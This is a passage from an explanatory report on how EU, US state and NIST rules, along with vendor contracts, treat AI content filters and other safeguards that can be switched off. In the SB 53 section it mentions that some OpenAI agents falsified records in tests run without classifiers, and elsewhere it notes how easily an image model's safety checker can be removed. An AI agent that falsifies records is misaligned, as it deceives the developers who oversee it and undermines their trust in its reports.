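The European Commission's *Article 25*, an official online copy of the provision, states that if the retailer makes a substantial modification and the tool remains high-risk, the retailer becomes its provider. The retailer would then need to manage the tool's risks, write technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment and register the system, among the duties listed in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). One click on a settings page could create these duties, and the retailer may not realise it has taken them on.

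The original vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the retailer adequate technical documentation, an explanation of known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception probably doesn't cover a vendor whose tool was high-risk from the start.

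The retailer can also become a provider without changing any filter settings. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. Data Protection Report gives the similar example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. The retailer would then have to do its own conformity assessment, which would cover the filter settings.

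Turning off the filter almost certainly doesn't make the retailer the provider of the underlying language model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance of July 2025 treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changes significantly. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one-third of the computing used in training, and switching off a separate filter involves no training. Orrick points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible after a model is modified, so this conclusion rests on guidance.

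Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the vendor's instructions require the filter to stay on, the retailer breaks this rule by turning it off, whether or not the change counts as substantial. A vendor that wants customers to keep a safeguard on should therefore say so in the instructions as well as in its marketing.

### What a high-risk system must log

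Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that could make the system dangerous or lead to a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to other law.

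Under Article 12, the system should record when a filter is turned off if doing so could be a substantial modification. This is an interpretation, since the article doesn't mention filters, but it follows closely from the wording. It is less clear that the system must record the filter's state for every request.

Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act lists in detail the minimum a system must record. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include safeguard settings.

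*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 research paper, argues that ordinary technical logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Companies typically log inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. In the retailer's case, a complete log of rankings wouldn't show that the personnel manager thought the filter was still on. The paper's reading is stricter than Article 12's wording, and regulators may not adopt it.

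### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties whether or not a customer's product is high-risk. Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. They must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

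Article 55 covers risks from use, so a provider that lets customers switch off a safeguard should include use with the safeguard off in its risk assessment. The article does not require any particular filter to stay on.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties, and lists filtering of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Providers that sign it must update the report they give the AI Office on a model if something materially undermines their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. Giving every customer a switch for the biological weapons filter would probably require an update, while approving one hospital for an unfiltered model probably wouldn't.

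The Code is more specific about who at the provider is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles under Commitment 8: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In its safety framework, the provider must describe who holds these roles, and it must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For filter exemptions, one manager could own the risk, a separate team could track how many customers have the filter off, and someone independent could check the work of both.

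Commitment 8 would help in cases like OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI named nobody who had approved running the agents without classifiers. But it covers the provider's own organisation, so it doesn't specify who on the retailer's staff may use the off switch.

Under the Act, turning off a safeguard counts as a serious incident only if it leads to a consequence such as a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code gives providers between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The Commission has published a reporting form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. It would make sense for a provider investigating an incident to report whether the safeguard was on, but if the customer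 kept the only logs, the provider may not know.

Companies that build systems on these models can also complain to the European Commission if a model provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, which include duties to share technical information. The recruitment tool's vendor could complain if a model provider withheld information that the Act entitles the vendor to. An unannounced change to a default filter would be grounds for a complaint only if it breached one of those articles.

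In this example, the AI Office would supervise the model provider, and a national authority would supervise the retailer. The national authority may need information from the AI Office to learn what the filter was supposed to do. The AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on a model developed within its own corporate group.

### The ban on intimate images and the safeguards it expects

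The EU AI Act deals most directly with runtime safeguards in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the Act's ninth prohibited practice.

Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the ban applies to providers of tools intended to make such images. It also applies to providers of other tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if those providers lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, trained refusals, runtime guardrails on prompts, content filters and abuse detection.

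To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. The provider must take into account foreseeable "circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". Removing the Stable Diffusion safety checker takes one argument in the code, so a provider that relied on such a checker would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if it had also removed sexual images from the training data. This assessment of the defence is an interpretation, since the recital doesn't explicitly discuss off switches.

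The provider must also respond to reported misuse, but only as far as is reasonable for the way it distributes the system. The ban therefore requires more of a company that runs an image tool on its own website than of one that has published a model for download.

The rule for deployers is narrower. They break it if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, including by getting around its safeguards. The rule doesn't ban turning off a filter for a lawful purpose or producing a prohibited image by accident. A medical publisher that disables a nudity filter to make anatomical drawings would be within the law, but someone who disables it to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image would be breaking it.

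Testers have some protection under the ban on child sexual abuse material. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a defence for legitimate work, and the Omnibus mentions red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. Before switching off a filter for this material, a tester should confirm that the country concerned recognises the defence, because the testing may otherwise be a serious crime.

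### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't regulate the retailer, and it has no specific rule about changes to filter settings. A developer could still face four questions when it switches off a safeguard or lets a customer do so:

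- **Does it have to publish anything?** Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They have 30 days to publish a material change with their reasons. A changed setting triggers this only if it also changes the framework.
- **Is it a new model?** Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They decide what counts as substantial and explain how in the framework. A separate filter leaves the model as it was, so turning it off probably doesn't count.
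- **Is it a reportable incident?** Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of loss of control or of a model deceiving its developer. A filter that is off isn't an incident on its own.
- **Did the company mislead anyone?** SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A developer that claimed to filter all requests about biological weapons while exempting some customers could break this rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

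The last question is the most useful for runtime settings, because answering it means comparing what a company said with what was running. The first also matters, because a developer that promises in its framework to keep a filter on breaks the law if it switches the filter off. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The Hugging Face attack would be a difficult case under the incident rule. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, which could fit the category of deceiving the developer. But that category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure exploit writing, so the exclusion may not apply. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require these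 summaries to list the safeguards that were off.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered some filter failures. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely, so most of the analysis of California's law also applies to it, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

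Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor who reads only a company's written policies could miss a filter that is off for a tenth of the company's traffic. Whether or not SB 315 requires it, the auditor should ask for the share of requests that ran without each safeguard and test some of the records.

Six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

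### NIST's controls for changes and records

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which has much more detailed rules for changing a setting. The table summarises the most relevant controls and applies them to a filter. Applying them this way is an interpretation, because NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general.

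| Control | What an organisation must do | For a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Review, approve and document the changes it has decided to control | Someone approves turning it off |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the effects on security and privacy before making a change | Someone tests the off state first |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Limit who can make changes | Ordinary users can't turn it off |
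| CM-6, configuration settings | Use the most restrictive settings that still allow the work, and approve exceptions | It is on unless a team needs it off |
| AU-3, audit record content | Record what happened, when, where, its source and outcome, and who was involved | The log identifies the change and the account that made it |
| AU-9, protection of audit records | Prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion | The person who turns it off can't erase the entry |

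Together these controls would deal with most of the problems in the retailer's case. The personnel department would have to explain why it wanted the filter off, and someone would test the rankings before approving the change. The main gap is in CM-3, which lets each organisation decide which types of change to control. A company could leave out changes to filter thresholds and still truthfully say that it follows the catalogue.

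US federal agencies generally have to use the catalogue for their information systems. It binds a private company only if the company has accepted it, for example in a contract to supply an agency. The German retailer does not have to follow it, although it would make a good checklist.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, which are selections of these controls adapted to particular kinds of system. The proposed uses included generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. An overlay could close the gap in CM-3 by specifying that changes to safeguard settings always need control, though it would bind only the organisations that adopt it.

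### What contracts can and can't shift

A contract can make customers responsible for a filter they turn off. Under its product terms as of 2025, Microsoft promised to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of its covered AI services, but only if they did not disable or evade the content filters and other safety systems. Azure OpenAI customers had to take further measures, including keeping the jailbreak filter in blocking mode.

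An Azure customer can turn off the jailbreak filter without asking Microsoft, but under Microsoft's terms it could then have to pay for its own defence if a newspaper sued over a copied article. The terms were less clear about a customer with Microsoft's approval to turn off the violence filter. Microsoft could hardly object to a change it had approved, but the customer should get written confirmation that the copyright protection still applies. The customer must also still follow Microsoft's code of conduct, so it remains responsible for how it uses the unfiltered model.

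Companies can decide by contract who pays, but not always who has duties under the AI Act. Article 25 expressly allows them to allocate the duties differently by contract when one puts its name on another's high-risk system, but the rule on substantial modifications has no such wording. On the natural reading, a retailer that substantially modifies such a system becomes the provider even if its contract names the vendor, though it may be able to recover some of its costs under the contract.

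The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI models, tools and components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

The recruitment tool's vendor could require the model provider, by contract, to give notice before a default filter changes, and could promise the retailer the same notice. It could also list the settings that its conformity assessment covers, so that the retailer would know before switching a setting off whether the vendor had tested the tool that way.
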